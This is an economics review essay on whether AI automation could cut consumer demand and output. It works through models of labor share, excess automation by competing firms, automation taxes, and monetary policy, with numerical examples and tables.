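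Rich households account for a large share of consumer spending, although estimates vary widely. Citrini Research says, without giving a source, that the top 10% of earners account for more than half of it and the top 20% for about 65%. Moody's Analytics has put the top 10%'s share at just under half. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' household survey, the top 20% account for only about 40%.

The survey probably misses some spending by the very rich, but the higher estimates are hard to reconcile with how much rich households save. If the top tenth saved 40% of its income and everyone else saved 8%, the top tenth would need about 60% of all after-tax income to do half the spending. Standard estimates of its share are well below that.

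The essay uses its figures to argue that losing well-paid jobs would be especially damaging, and suggests that a 2% fall in white-collar employment would cut discretionary spending by 3–4%. But most of the people who profit from AI would also be in the top tenth. If rich households spend so much, these people should replace much of the spending lost when other well-paid workers lose their jobs. The argument works only if well-paid employees spend most of their income and owners spend little of theirs. That may be true of a manager with a mortgage and a billionaire with shares, but a figure for the whole top tenth can't show it because it combines employees and owners.

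The income that owners save could fund investment, but in recent decades much of it has not done so. In *The Saving Glut of the Rich* (2020), Atif Mian, Ludwig Straub and Amir Sufi found that the richest 1% of Americans had saved much more since the early 1980s without a matching rise in investment. Most of the extra saving went to other households and the government as loans. The borrowers spent the money, which kept demand up but left them with debts to repay.

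AI may be changing that pattern by giving savers something new to invest in. In February 2026, Citadel Securities estimated spending on AI infrastructure at $650 billion, or about 2% of GDP. That would offset a modest loss of consumer spending if the equipment came from domestic suppliers, but it would be far too little if most wages disappeared.

### How far would wages have to fall?

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas worked out when a shift of income from workers to owners would shrink the economy. He starts with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts using equipment that belongs to 10 owners. If machines take over the fishing, the workers can all pick coconuts, and output rises. If machines also take over coconut picking, the workers have no income. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day, so the island produces 200 items a day even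 though its machines could produce 10,000.

In his model of a larger economy, firms produce only what people buy. Some consumption, which Imas calls baseline consumption, does not depend on income. It rises when goods get cheaper, but only up to the point where people have enough. Beyond that, workers spend 90 cents of each dollar they receive and owners spend 20 cents. Imas chose these figures as illustrations. To find the economy's marginal propensity to consume, he averages the two according to how much of the income each group gets. Output is then:

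output = baseline consumption ÷ (1 − the economy's marginal propensity to consume)

In his example, AI lowers prices by 30% and labor's share of income from 60% to 5%:

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Labor share | 60% | 5% |
| The economy's marginal propensity to consume | 0.62 | 0.235 |
| Baseline consumption | 38 | 40 |
| Output | 100 | 52 |

Output falls by 48%, even though the economy could now produce much more than before.

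Imas doubts this would happen, partly because the labor share would have to fall so far. But how far it would have to fall depends on how much more people buy when prices drop. If baseline consumption rises only from 38 to 40, as in the table, output shrinks as soon as the labor share falls below 57%. If baseline consumption doubles to 76, the labor share can fall to about 6% before output shrinks. If baseline consumption reaches 80, output does not shrink even if wages disappear.

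The 57% threshold looks far too sensitive. The US labor share fell from 65% in the early 1950s to 53% in 2026, while the economy grew many times over. The simple model leaves out investment and allows little room for new products.

When Imas adds investment to his model, it starts at 15% of output. If investment stayed at 15% after wages collapsed, output would drop from 100 to about 37. To keep output at 100, investment would have to rise above 50%. Even in China, which has had the biggest investment boom of any large economy, investment peaked at a little under half of GDP. Lower interest rates would normally encourage firms to invest more, so output would collapse only if rates also could not fall far enough.

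New products make it less likely that people will run out of things to buy. Imas borrows an example from the economist Luis Garicano. The real price of light fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, but nobody wanted 40,000 times as much light, so people spent the money on other things. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research organization Epoch, gave Patel a similar example. A Mongolian of centuries ago might have expected that richer people would soon have enough horses, yogurt and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found many new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending.

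Even owners who didn't want to consume more could keep investing. Patel finds it hard to believe that they would stop building data centers and chip factories just when AI could do almost any job. When Trammell told Imas that the conditions for negative growth were implausible, Imas replied that this was the point of his essay.

These arguments make a permanent collapse unlikely, but a much smaller shock could cause an ordinary recession. An economy that could grow by 10% but grows by only 2% may have high unemployment even though it isn't shrinking. Imas himself expects weak demand to pull growth toward the lower end of current AI forecasts. Citadel Securities says a sustained fall in demand would require, among other things, almost total replacement of labor and no fiscal response, but a two-year slump could occur under much weaker conditions. US unemployment reached 10% in 2009, even though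 AI had replaced almost no workers and the government was spending heavily to support demand.

### An economy with few wages

In *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, former labor secretary Robert Reich (2026) writes that people in the AI industry have no answer when he asks who will buy their products once AI has destroyed millions of jobs. In economists' models of economies where machines do most of the work, the results depend heavily on who owns the machines and who pays for new ones.

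*Robots Are Us*, by Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Jeffrey Sachs, is one of the more pessimistic models. People in it live for two periods of 30 to 40 years each, working and saving in the first and spending everything they have in the second. Firms make goods from physical capital and computer code, and workers either write code or provide personal services.

Then a new technology makes code last longer. Coders are in demand at first, so wages rise, the young save more and the economy grows. But as old code piles up, firms need fewer people to write new code. Kotlikoff says that young coders are in effect competing with dead ones. Coders move into personal services, which pushes down pay there too. Young people now earn less, so they save less. Their saving is the only source of new capital, so the capital stock shrinks.

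In one simulation that Imas describes, national income first rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below where it started. Wages drop by 25% and the capital stock by 65%. That result assumes a saving propensity of 0.2. At 0.85, the same technology leaves people permanently better off. Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) also found in *Robots* that later generations were more likely to lose when saving was low. In some versions of their model, small improvements in robots harmed later generations, but large ones helped them.

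Kotlikoff describes *Robots Are Us* as a case of weak demand destroying supply, because the young cannot afford to buy enough capital. Firms in the model sell everything they make, but people save too little, so the economy gradually loses the capacity to produce. This is very different from the slump in Imas's model, where owners save too much and goods go unsold.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a much more optimistic result for output. He assumes that AI will eventually be able to do all economically valuable work and that computing power will grow without limit. Computers then end up doing at least part of every kind of work that is essential to growth, such as producing energy. Other jobs, for example in hospitality or live entertainment, may remain entirely human.

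Once computers can do a worker's job, the worker's labor is worth as much as the computing power needed to replace it. Suppose everyone's work is equivalent to 100 units of computing, and computers supply another 100. Workers then receive half of all income. If computers later supply 9,900 units, output is 50 times larger but total wages are unchanged, so workers' share of income falls to 1%. That share approaches zero as computing keeps growing.

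Restrepo also shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. If they were lower, workers could do better by moving to a zone without AI and producing what they used to. But workers there might need land or energy for which AI companies could outbid them. The result also covers only total wages, so some workers could lose a lot when AI learns the last of their tasks.

This economy could be a long way off by Restrepo's measure. He cites a 2023 estimate that the world's computers can perform 10²¹ operations per second, and estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the capacity of those computers. But AI may need much less computing than a brain to do the same job, so the labor share could fall much sooner.

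The models differ most in what they assume about ownership and saving:

| | Imas's demand model | *Robots Are Us* | Restrepo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the machines | A separate group of owners | Older people who saved when young | Owners of computing power, not specified further |
| Who saves | Mostly the owners | The young, out of their wages | No one decides; computing grows by assumption |
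| Can goods go unsold? | Yes | No | No |
| What happens to output | Can fall far below potential | Can fall because capital shrinks | Grows with computing power |

In Restrepo's model, output rises because computing power grows whether or not anyone earns wages. If new computers had to be paid for out of young workers' savings, as capital is in *Robots Are Us*, lower wages could stop that growth. *Robots Are Us* looks less realistic on this point, because very rich people do not usually spend everything before they die. Patel gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who could have Meta pay out its wealth in dividends and spend his share, but prefers to let the company build more data centers. Trammell adds that people who never feel they have enough capital will save the most, and so will eventually own most of the capital.

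If he is right, owners would buy most of what the economy produced, and much of it would be data centers, power plants and robots. Output could keep growing for a long time even if most people's consumption did not.

Spreading ownership would change that. Restrepo suggests that governments could treat computing power as a public resource, like land, and share the returns. Imas prefers a national investment fund that pays every citizen dividends on shares they cannot sell. The dividends would give people without wages money to spend, and the fund would hold capital for them even if they could not afford to save.

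## Would firms hold back if they saw demand falling?

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that competing firms would keep cutting jobs even if they all foresaw the damage to their own sales. This is because each firm's job cuts mostly reduce its rivals' sales, which is the demand externality described earlier. The paper's algebra is sound, but the size of the problem depends heavily on where the money saved by cutting jobs goes.

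### What each firm gains and loses

The model has N identical firms in one sector. For each task, a firm pays either a worker's wage, w, or a smaller sum, c, for AI. Using AI saves the firm s = w − c per task.

A displaced worker replaces a fraction η of the lost wage with income from a new job or benefits. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the sector's products. Each automated task therefore costs the sector this much in sales:

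ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

The firms share the sector's sales equally, so a firm that automates a task loses only ℓ/N itself. With integration costs that rise steadily from zero to k, as in the earlier example, a firm that has automated a fraction α of its tasks pays kα to integrate the next one. It stops when that cost equals its own net gain, s − ℓ/N. If the firms chose together to maximize their combined profit, they would count the whole loss of sales:

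- share of tasks each firm automates = (s − ℓ/N) ÷ k
- share that maximizes combined profit = (s − ℓ) ÷ k

The earlier example of a $100,000 worker and a $30,000 AI system fits this model, with a saving of $70,000. Suppose there are seven such firms, displaced workers replace 30% of their pay, workers spend half their income in the sector, and the hardest task costs $100,000 to integrate. These values come from one of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrations, converted to dollars, and are not estimates. Each displaced worker loses $70,000 in income, which reduces the sector's sales by $35,000, or $5,000 per firm. In the model, every firm automates 65% of its tasks, but their combined profit would be highest if each automated 35%.

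Firms automate too much because each one doesn't bear the losses it causes its rivals. For example, a firm that has automated half its tasks might spend $50,000 to integrate the next one. This saves the firm $70,000 in costs and loses it $5,000 in sales, so it gains $15,000 after paying for integration. Its six rivals lose $30,000 between them, which leaves the seven firms $15,000 worse off in total.

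If the firm held back, it would give up the $15,000 and still lose sales whenever a rival automated. Automating is its best choice whatever the others do, which makes it what game theorists call a dominant strategy. Even if all the firms agreed that they were automating too much, each would still profit from continuing.

In this example, the firms lose most of the benefit of AI. Compared with no automation, profit rises by an average of $1,625 per task across all tasks, when it could have risen by $6,125. Workers' income falls to about 55% of its original level, instead of 76%. If the AI cost more than $35,000 per task, the firms would be worse off than without it.

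The outcome is most extreme when integration costs nothing. If the AI costs $80,000, a firm saves $20,000 on each task it automates and loses $5,000 in sales, so it automates every task. Once all seven firms have done this, each has lost $35,000 in sales per task to save $20,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is worse when AI is only slightly cheaper than workers.

### More firms and better new jobs

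The gap between what firms do and what would maximize their combined profit is ℓ(1 − 1/N) ÷ k. It grows with the number of firms and shrinks as displaced workers find better-paid jobs:

| Firms | Lost pay that workers replace | Tasks firms automate | Tasks automated at maximum combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 30% | 52.5% | 35% |
| 7 | 30% | 65% | 35% |
| Very many | 30% | 70% | 35% |
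| 7 | 75% | 68% | 57.5% |
| 7 | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 7 | 120% | 71% | 80% |

A firm with no competitors bears the whole loss of sales when it replaces workers with AI, so it stops automating at the right point. With two firms, automation exceeds that point by half of the largest possible gap. More competition widens the gap, even though competition usually benefits customers.

The 75% row is close to the share of earnings that experienced Pennsylvania workers eventually replaced after layoffs in the 1980s. In that row, the gap is about 11 percentage points instead of 30. If displaced workers moved into jobs that paid more than their old ones, firms would automate too little, because each firm would receive only a seventh of the extra spending it created. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention that building data centers and power plants might create such jobs, but they think replacement is well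 below 100% in most economies.

### Which policies would change the decision?

In this model, a policy changes how much firms automate only if it changes whether automating one more task is profitable. A tax on profits doesn't change this, because the firm keeps part of any gain. If the next task adds $15,000 to profit, a 30% tax leaves the firm with $10,500, so it still has a reason to automate the task. This assumes the firm can deduct its AI and integration costs the same way it deducts wages, which real tax codes don't always allow.

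A universal basic income also leaves firms' decision to automate unchanged. Everyone receives the same payment whether or not they lose their job, so it adds a fixed amount to sales however much firms automate. It would still raise living standards, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say their result is not a judgment on every kind of basic income. Payments that go only to displaced workers are different because they replace lost wages, which reduces the loss of sales.

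Retraining works in the same way if it leads to better-paid jobs. If it let workers replace 65% of their lost pay instead of 30%, the gap would shrink from 30 points to 15, mainly because automation would do less harm. Firms would automate slightly more than before, at 67.5% of their tasks.

Giving workers a share of profits returns some of the savings from automation to people who buy from the sector, but it has little effect on how much firms automate. Firms would automate about 64% of their tasks if workers received half of all profits, and 61% if workers received all of them. No firm would share profits voluntarily, because it would get back only about 7 cents in sales for each dollar it shared.

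An agreement among firms could do more. If four of the seven acted as a group, each of them would automate 50%. But every member would gain by secretly automating more, and rivals cannot easily observe one another's operations.

An automation tax ends excess automation by charging each firm for the sales its rivals lose when it automates. In the example, the right rate is $30,000 per automated task. At the halfway point, this turns the $15,000 gain from automating one more task into a $15,000 loss, so firms stop at 35%. They would still have reason to oppose the tax. Averaged over all its tasks, automated or not, a firm would pay $10,500 per task, while ending excess automation would raise its profit by only $4,500 per task. If the government shared the revenue equally among the firms, they would all be better off. If it spent the money on helping displaced workers into better jobs, the necessary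 tax rate would fall over time.

The government would need to know how much of their lost income displaced workers recover, and a wrong estimate could be costly. Choi of Washington University and Paul Connell of Wisconsin studied this risk in a different model of automation and found that a tax designed for AI that replaces workers causes large losses if AI instead makes workers more valuable, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* (2026). They propose taxing automation when real wages fall and subsidizing it when real wages rise. The government would then not have to predict AI's effect, but real wages also change with inflation and energy prices, so the rule could respond to wage changes that AI did not cause.

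### Where does the saved money go?

In the basic model, only workers' spending responds to automation. The firms' owners, the AI supplier and the people who integrate the AI buy nothing from the sector. Whether this assumption is reasonable depends on how much of the economy the sector covers.

If the sector is a single industry on which workers spend 1% of their income, automating a task reduces the industry's sales by only $700. Seven firms acting separately would then automate 69.9% of their tasks, compared with 69.3% if they acted together, so excess automation would almost disappear. The loss can be as large as $35,000 only if the sector covers a big part of the economy, but then owners and AI companies' employees must buy from it too.

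Their spending makes a large difference. In the earlier economy-wide example, total spending fell by $35,000 in the first round if the employer kept the saving as profit and the worker had no new income. If the worker instead finds a job paying $30,000 and spends $27,000 of it, total spending falls by only $8,000, about an eighth of the $63,000 drop in the worker's own spending.

In an extension of their model, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that owners' spending narrows but doesn't close the gap between how much firms automate and how much would maximize their combined profit. If owners spent 40% of their profits in the sector, the seven firms would automate about 62% of their tasks instead of 65%, but their combined profit would still be highest at 35%.

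This conclusion depends on treating integration costs as money that nobody receives. Suppose owners spent half their profits in the sector. They would spend $35,000 of each $70,000 saving there, exactly what displaced workers stop spending. The model still gives a 26-point gap, because integration costs reduce profits and therefore owners' spending. But firms pay those costs to engineers, consultants and software companies. If these recipients also spent half the money in the sector, total sales would not change, and firms would automate 70% of their tasks whether they acted separately or together.

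Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a one-sector model understates the problem, since layoffs in one industry reduce sales in all the others. That is true, but the people who receive the money firms save can also spend it in other industries.

### Prices, wages and new competitors

In the basic model, the sector always produces the same amount, whether people or machines do the work. If buyers spend 10% less, prices fall by 10% and everything still sells. Firms lose revenue, and their customers get the same products for less money. In an ordinary slump, firms would instead pile up unsold goods and cut production.

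In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Albrecht objects to the Citrini scenario's claim that its spiral of layoffs has no natural brake. "There is a natural brake," he writes. "It's called prices." When supply rises, prices fall and people buy more. Prices already adjust freely in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, but falling prices would not stop firms from automating, because a firm that held back would have to accept the same lower price. Albrecht's objection still weakens their conclusion that everyone loses, because they measure workers' losses in dollars of income. A displaced worker whose income falls by 20% can buy just as much if prices also fall by 20%.

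Fixed output also makes automation look less valuable than it would be if the freed workers produced something else. The 35% optimum counts only profits. A planner who also cared about workers' income would want less automation. In the example, a planner who valued a dollar of wages just half as much as a dollar of profit would ban automation altogether. This can happen because automation in the model saves money without producing anything extra.

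The problem of competition remains even if AI produces more than a worker. A firm that automates can then sell more and take customers from its rivals. Since all firms try to do this, none gains market share, but all automate more than they would have otherwise. This widens the gap, and a tax based only on lost sales is too low to close it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure leaves out part of the benefit to buyers, who get more goods for each dollar.

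In Unpopular Front's *Marx, Keynes, and AI*, the writer John Ganz compares this race to Karl Marx's account of competition and to the economist James Crotty's "competitively coerced investment", in which firms spend heavily because they fear what will happen if rivals do so first. Ganz finds an automation tax too mild and wants society to decide how quickly firms automate and how much capacity they build. In the basic model, though, the right tax leads to the same amount of automation that a planner maximizing combined profit would choose. A case for public control of investment would therefore have to rest on other goals, or on doubts that a government could set and collect the tax.

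Falling wages would slow automation by making workers cheaper compared with AI. If layoffs pushed the wage down to $80,000, the saving per task would drop to $50,000 and firms would automate 46% of their tasks. At that wage, their combined profit would be highest if they automated 22%, so a gap of 24 points would remain. The gap would close only if wages fell almost to the price of the AI, and workers who kept their jobs would then be much poorer.

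Allowing firms to enter and leave the market does not solve the problem either. Lower profits could drive some firms out, and each survivor would then bear more of the lost sales, giving it more reason to hold back. But Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas tried a wide range of parameter values and found that, in over 94% of cases that met their conditions, enough firms remained for excess automation to continue. A basic income could make excess automation slightly worse by raising sales and attracting more firms.

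All these results assume identical firms. Takuma Kimura has extended the model to let the rate at which the economy reabsorbs displaced workers vary. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) considers the case where automation also erodes a firm's capabilities. Such erosion changes neither the amount of automation nor the right tax as long as all firms are alike, but total losses are larger if some firms automate more than others.

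### When firms wait for one another

Economists have long studied a similar problem in poor countries trying to industrialize. In *Industrialization and the Big Push* (1989), Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny described an economy where a modern factory is expensive to build and is profitable only if it has enough customers. One factory alone may lose money. If many open together and pay more than traditional work, workers at each factory buy the others' products, and all the factories can be profitable. The higher wages are essential in this version because they let a factory increase demand for other firms even when it loses money.

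The firms in that model would all build if they expected the others to build, whereas those in the AI Layoff Trap would automate too much whatever they expected. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) shows that if human teams are a fixed cost, whether firms automate can also depend on what they expect other firms to do.

In the model, local firms such as law offices and design studios already use AI, and choose whether to keep a team of specialists working with it. A firm with a team provides better service and keeps more of each dollar of sales after paying for AI. But it has to pay the team even when business is slow, while a firm without a team pays only for the AI it uses.

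Suppose a firm with a team keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales, and one without a team keeps 70 cents. The team costs $100,000 a year, so it is worth keeping only if sales exceed $500,000. If every firm in the area keeps its team, the specialists' local spending brings each firm's sales to $550,000. If they all automate, sales fall to $470,000. A firm's yearly profit then depends on what the others do:

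| | Others keep their teams | Others automate |
|---|---|---|
| The firm keeps its team | $395,000 | $323,000 |
| The firm automates | $385,000 | $329,000 |

Each firm does best by doing what the others do. Each could earn $395,000 if they all kept their teams, but once all have automated, a firm that rebuilt its team alone would lose $6,000 a year. Falling sales make automation more attractive here, because firms want to shed a payroll they can no longer cover. Since firms reorganize at different times, a widespread belief that demand will fall can by itself start the decline.

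Banerjee and Wang therefore recommend a different policy, in which firms that automate would pay firms that keep their teams, much as carmakers in California that sell too few electric vehicles buy credits from those that sell more. The payments would cost the government nothing and would end once teams had returned, since each firm would then want to keep its team. When automation is a dominant strategy, by contrast, the tax must stay in place as long as displaced workers earn less than before.

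The result depends on money leaving the area and on human teams adding enough value. In the simplest case, AI fees and profits both go to people elsewhere, which fits a city or a country that imports AI better than it fits the US as a whole. Local ownership keeps profits in the area, but it can widen the range of conditions in which both outcomes are possible, because AI fees still leave. If better AI let automated firms keep 75 cents of each dollar instead of 70, teams would not add enough value to pay for themselves even with sales of $550,000, and every firm would automate.

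### Workers who cannot borrow

Firms could automate too quickly even if total spending never fell. Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi show this in *Inefficient Automation* (2025), using a model in which displaced workers take time to move to new occupations and cannot borrow enough to get by in the meantime. The losses from automation come early, while many of the gains arrive only after workers find new jobs.

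Suppose automating a job costs workers $10,000 this year and brings them $11,000 next year. Workers who could borrow at 5% interest would accept this, since they could repay $10,500 next year and keep $500. A displaced worker who cannot borrow may have to miss rent payments this year, and would rather have the $10,000 now. Firms decide using the market interest rate and ignore the fact that some displaced workers cannot borrow at that rate, so they automate too fast.

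Beraja and Zorzi find that a government should tax automation to slow it down if it cannot fully support displaced workers in other ways, even if it has no interest in reducing inequality. Better loans or unemployment insurance would weaken the case for a tax by letting workers keep up their spending until they found new jobs. These measures would also help in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, but there the benefit would come from preserving other firms' sales.

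The way automation divides income can also be a reason to tax it. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) uses a model in which interest rates adjust to balance the market for savings. In a scenario where automation mainly benefits firms and highly skilled workers, the best tax by a measure that gives weight to other workers is high enough to prevent automation entirely. According to the paper, that result "should not be attributed to a standalone aggregate-demand force".

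These explanations would look different in economic data. The problem Beraja and Zorzi describe could exist during a boom, with profits rising and only displaced workers spending less. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits during mass layoffs, a combination that would be hard to explain if AI were only cutting costs. US data for late 2026 show neither mass layoffs from AI nor a squeeze on business income.

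## Can monetary and fiscal policy keep demand up?

When spending is weak, a central bank can cut interest rates to encourage borrowing, and a government can cut taxes or spend more. Fornaro and Wolf built their model to test how well such policies could offset a fall in demand caused by automation. In their main example, an advance in AI raises output by 10% in the long run if the central bank keeps everyone employed. If the central bank leaves the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged, the same advance lowers output by about 7%.

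### How the slump happens

Nine-tenths of the people in the model are workers, who spend everything they earn. The other tenth own all the capital and save part of their income because they value wealth for its own sake. They save a larger share as they get richer. AI increases the number of tasks that machines can do, and firms automate all of these tasks because machines are cheaper. Capital's share of income equals the share of tasks done by machines, so automating another 3% of tasks moves 3% of national income from workers to owners. Wages adjust slowly, so weak spending leads to unemployment.

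Suppose the economy produces $100, with $60 going to workers and $40 to owners. Workers spend their $60, so for everything to sell, owners must spend their whole $40. With Fornaro and Wolf's numbers, owners consume about $11 and invest the other $29.

AI then raises capital's share from 40% to 43%. If output stayed at $100, workers would earn $57 instead of $60 and spend $3 less. Owners would receive $3 more but spend very little of it, so firms would sell less and cut production. Workers lose another 57 cents of income for each dollar of lost output, so they cut their spending again. Output stops falling at $93, where owners' income is back to $40 and workers earn $53.

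Capital's share multiplied by output is therefore the same before and after:

new output ÷ old output = old capital share ÷ new capital share = 40 ÷ 43 = 0.93

This happens because workers spend everything they earn, which leaves owners to buy the rest. At the given interest rate, owners' spending matches their income only when that income is $40. Owners as a group therefore gain nothing from automation, although each firm had a good reason to automate. By the model's formula for employment, the number of jobs falls by about 13%, roughly twice the loss in the Great Recession.

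The 7% fall in output depends on workers spending every cent, but not on how thrifty the owners are. Fornaro and Wolf's numbers imply that owners consume about 5 cents of each extra dollar of yearly profit. If owners consumed 50 cents, spending would fall less at first, but they would then cut back more as output fell, and output would still settle at $93. If workers instead spend 90 cents of an extra dollar and owners 40 cents, as in the earlier example of the $100,000 worker, output falls by 4.8%.

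Letting investment change makes no difference in the long run if the interest rate stays the same. Automation gives firms more uses for machines, but weak sales make new machines less profitable. In the model, these two effects cancel out, and investment stays at $29.

By this formula, the fall in labor's share since the early 1950s should have reduced US output by about a quarter, but new technology, investment and borrowing kept the economy growing. The 7% figure is still useful as a measure of how much demand other spending or lower interest rates would have to replace.

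### What full employment changes

Suppose the central bank instead sets the interest rate at whatever level keeps everyone employed. Output then rises gradually to $110:

| | Before AI | Fixed real interest rate | Full employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | 40% | 43% | 43% |
| Output | $100 | $93 | $110 |
| Workers' income and spending | $60 | $53 | $63 |
| Owners' income | $40 | $40 | $47 |

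Workers lose income at first. With existing machines, automating 3% more of the tasks raises full-employment output by only about 0.6%, so workers' income falls from $60 to about $57. It returns to $60 only when output reaches $105, which requires much more capital. Even after output has risen by the full $10, about two-thirds of the increase goes into investment to maintain the larger stock of machines.

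Fornaro and Wolf assumed the 10% gain as a compromise between Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 1% to output over a decade and much more optimistic forecasts, and they call their calibration "highly speculative". If the same shift in income came with a long-run gain of less than about 5%, workers would end up poorer even if the central bank helped all of them find jobs, because it cannot make automation productive enough to raise their pay.

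### Would AI raise or lower inflation?

Kevin Warsh, who became chairman of the Federal Reserve in 2026, has long argued that AI will hold prices down. He wrote in a 2025 newspaper article that AI "will be a significant disinflationary force" (quoted in Lenzu, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy*). If hourly pay rises 4% a year and output per hour rises 2%, the labor cost of each product rises 2%. If AI makes output per hour rise 3% instead, that cost rises only 1%, so firms can raise prices more slowly without losing profit. The Fed could then allow faster growth, and perhaps cut interest rates, without causing inflation.

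Fornaro and Wolf mention Warsh's view but reach the opposite conclusion for the first years of automation. When machines take over tasks, firms want fewer workers at the existing wage. For everyone to stay employed, wages must fall relative to the prices of the goods workers produce. Employers rarely cut dollar wages, so this happens through higher prices.

In the example, if automation came all at once and dollar wages did not change, prices would have to rise by about 4.6% to keep everyone employed. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, automation is spread over several years and firms can build more machines, so inflation rises only temporarily and later falls slightly below the central bank's target. A central bank that tried to prevent any rise in inflation would have to raise interest rates early on, which would put people out of work.

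Warsh's argument works better if the productivity gains come quickly. If the entire 10% gain came at once, prices in the same example would fall by about 4%. The danger is greatest with "so-so" automation, which replaces workers but saves firms little.

Real wages don't have to fall, either. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, show that automation can raise wages while reducing labor's share of income, and that the labor share at which wages peak depends on the amount of capital per worker. This fits the later years in Fornaro and Wolf's model, when firms have built more machines. US firms are already building huge data centers before many workers have lost their jobs, so real wages might fall less than in the model's early years.

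In late 2026, AI was adding to inflation in another way, as data center construction increased demand for chips, electricity and copper. Many of Warsh's colleagues at the Fed blamed this demand for rising prices, according to Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*. In October, smartphone prices rose at the fastest pace on record. Levin (2026), in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, called Warsh's argument a long-run bet because AI was raising prices at the time.

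Lenzu, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, says that AI lowers inflation only if it raises productivity by more than it raises firms' input costs. Adopting AI can reduce productivity at first, while staff learn new systems and reorganize their work. People who expect AI to make them richer may also spend more before the economy can produce more. Fed Governor Lisa Cook similarly said that AI could eventually restrain inflation but might raise prices in the meantime.

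US data do not yet show the productivity gains that Warsh's argument depends on. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity growth was still slightly below its long-run average, and prices rose faster than labor costs. Even if AI slowed the growth of labor costs, firms might keep part of the saving instead of passing it on. The figures also don't match Fornaro and Wolf's early phase, in which productivity grows fast while inflation is high and the labor market is weak. The economics newsletter The Overshoot concluded from second-quarter data that the excitement about productivity reflected expectations more than results.

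Warsh has become more cautious. In October 2026 he warned of an AI "shock" and said the path to greater wealth might be "very bumpy", according to ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026). In a speech on November 16 he said productivity growth had not yet clearly "broken out". Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) describes his three scenarios. AI might bring fast growth with nearly full employment, or fast growth with higher unemployment as machines replace workers. It might also disappoint investors, causing stock prices to fall and unemployment to rise. In the job displacement scenario, unemployment rises as in Fornaro and Wolf's slump, but output still grows faster than its long-run average.

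### Higher interest rates now, lower ones later?

The natural interest rate is the inflation-adjusted rate at which an economy stays at full employment. A central bank's rate encourages spending if it is below the natural rate and discourages spending if it is above. If AI lowered the natural rate by a percentage point and the Fed left its own rate unchanged, monetary policy would become tighter.

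Fed Vice Chair Philip Jefferson has argued that AI could raise interest rates. Rugaber reports his view that permanently faster productivity growth may make firms want to invest more, which increases their demand for borrowed money. This could happen even if inflation falls. Households may also save less if they expect to be richer. In the standard model that Lenzu uses:

natural rate = households' impatience + σ × expected growth

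The symbol σ measures how strongly the natural rate responds to growth. If σ is 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 3% a year raises the natural rate by one percentage point. The rate stays higher only if growth stays faster, so if AI raises output by 10% over a decade and growth then returns to normal, the natural rate eventually does too.

Interest rates might rise only modestly even if growth is very fast. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates how much growth AI companies' investment implies. In its model, annual growth eventually averages about 7%, with a lot of uncertainty, but the risk-free interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* notes that people in the model save heavily as a precaution because they don't know whether the boom will happen. It contrasts the small rise with Chow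 and colleagues' finding that AI could have a large effect on interest rates.

Fornaro and Wolf say their outlook could be too pessimistic if AI speeds up scientific discovery. Higher expected growth would then increase investment and owners' consumption, and demand might rise instead of falling. Even their main example begins with an investment boom that raises the natural interest rate. Once firms have built the machines they need, the rate falls because workers spend less relative to output. By their numbers, it falls from 5.5% to about 4.7% in the long run.

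Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, finds the same pattern in a model where everyone who wants to work has a job. Optimistic investors value AI companies too highly and build a lot of capital. Interest rates rise because the owners must cut their own consumption to pay for it. The new capital then makes the owners richer, and richer owners want to save more, which lowers the interest rate:

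long-run interest rate = ρ ÷ (1 + θ × owners' wealth)

In this formula, ρ is the owners' impatience to consume and θ is how strongly they want to hold wealth. For example, if ρ is 6% and θ times wealth is 1, the interest rate is 3%. If wealth then rises by half, the rate falls to 2.4%.

The boom's lasting benefit depends on when investors realize they were too optimistic. If they realize it before enough data centers and other equipment exist, investment collapses and the economy drifts back to where it started. If they realize it later, stock prices can fall while the capital stays in use. Wages are then higher than before the boom because firms also add conventional equipment for workers to use, although workers' share of income is lower. Caballero's model leaves out unemployment, so it cannot show how many people would lose their jobs when stock prices fell. In the model, owners' saving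 need not cause a slump if interest rates can fall far enough for others to use the money.

Past data are consistent with a link between low labor shares and low interest rates. *The R\*–Labor Share Nexus* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), by Sophia Cho and New York Fed president John Williams, compares labor's share of US business output with estimates of the natural rate since 1970. Between 1970 and 2000, the labor share ranged from 60% to 65% and the natural rate from 2.5% to 4%. In recent years, the labor share has been about 55% and the natural rate about 1%. A natural rate one point lower goes with a labor share about 2.5 points lower. By that ratio, the three-point shift in Fornaro and Wolf's example would go with a natural rate a little over one point lower, close to the 0.8-point fall in their model.

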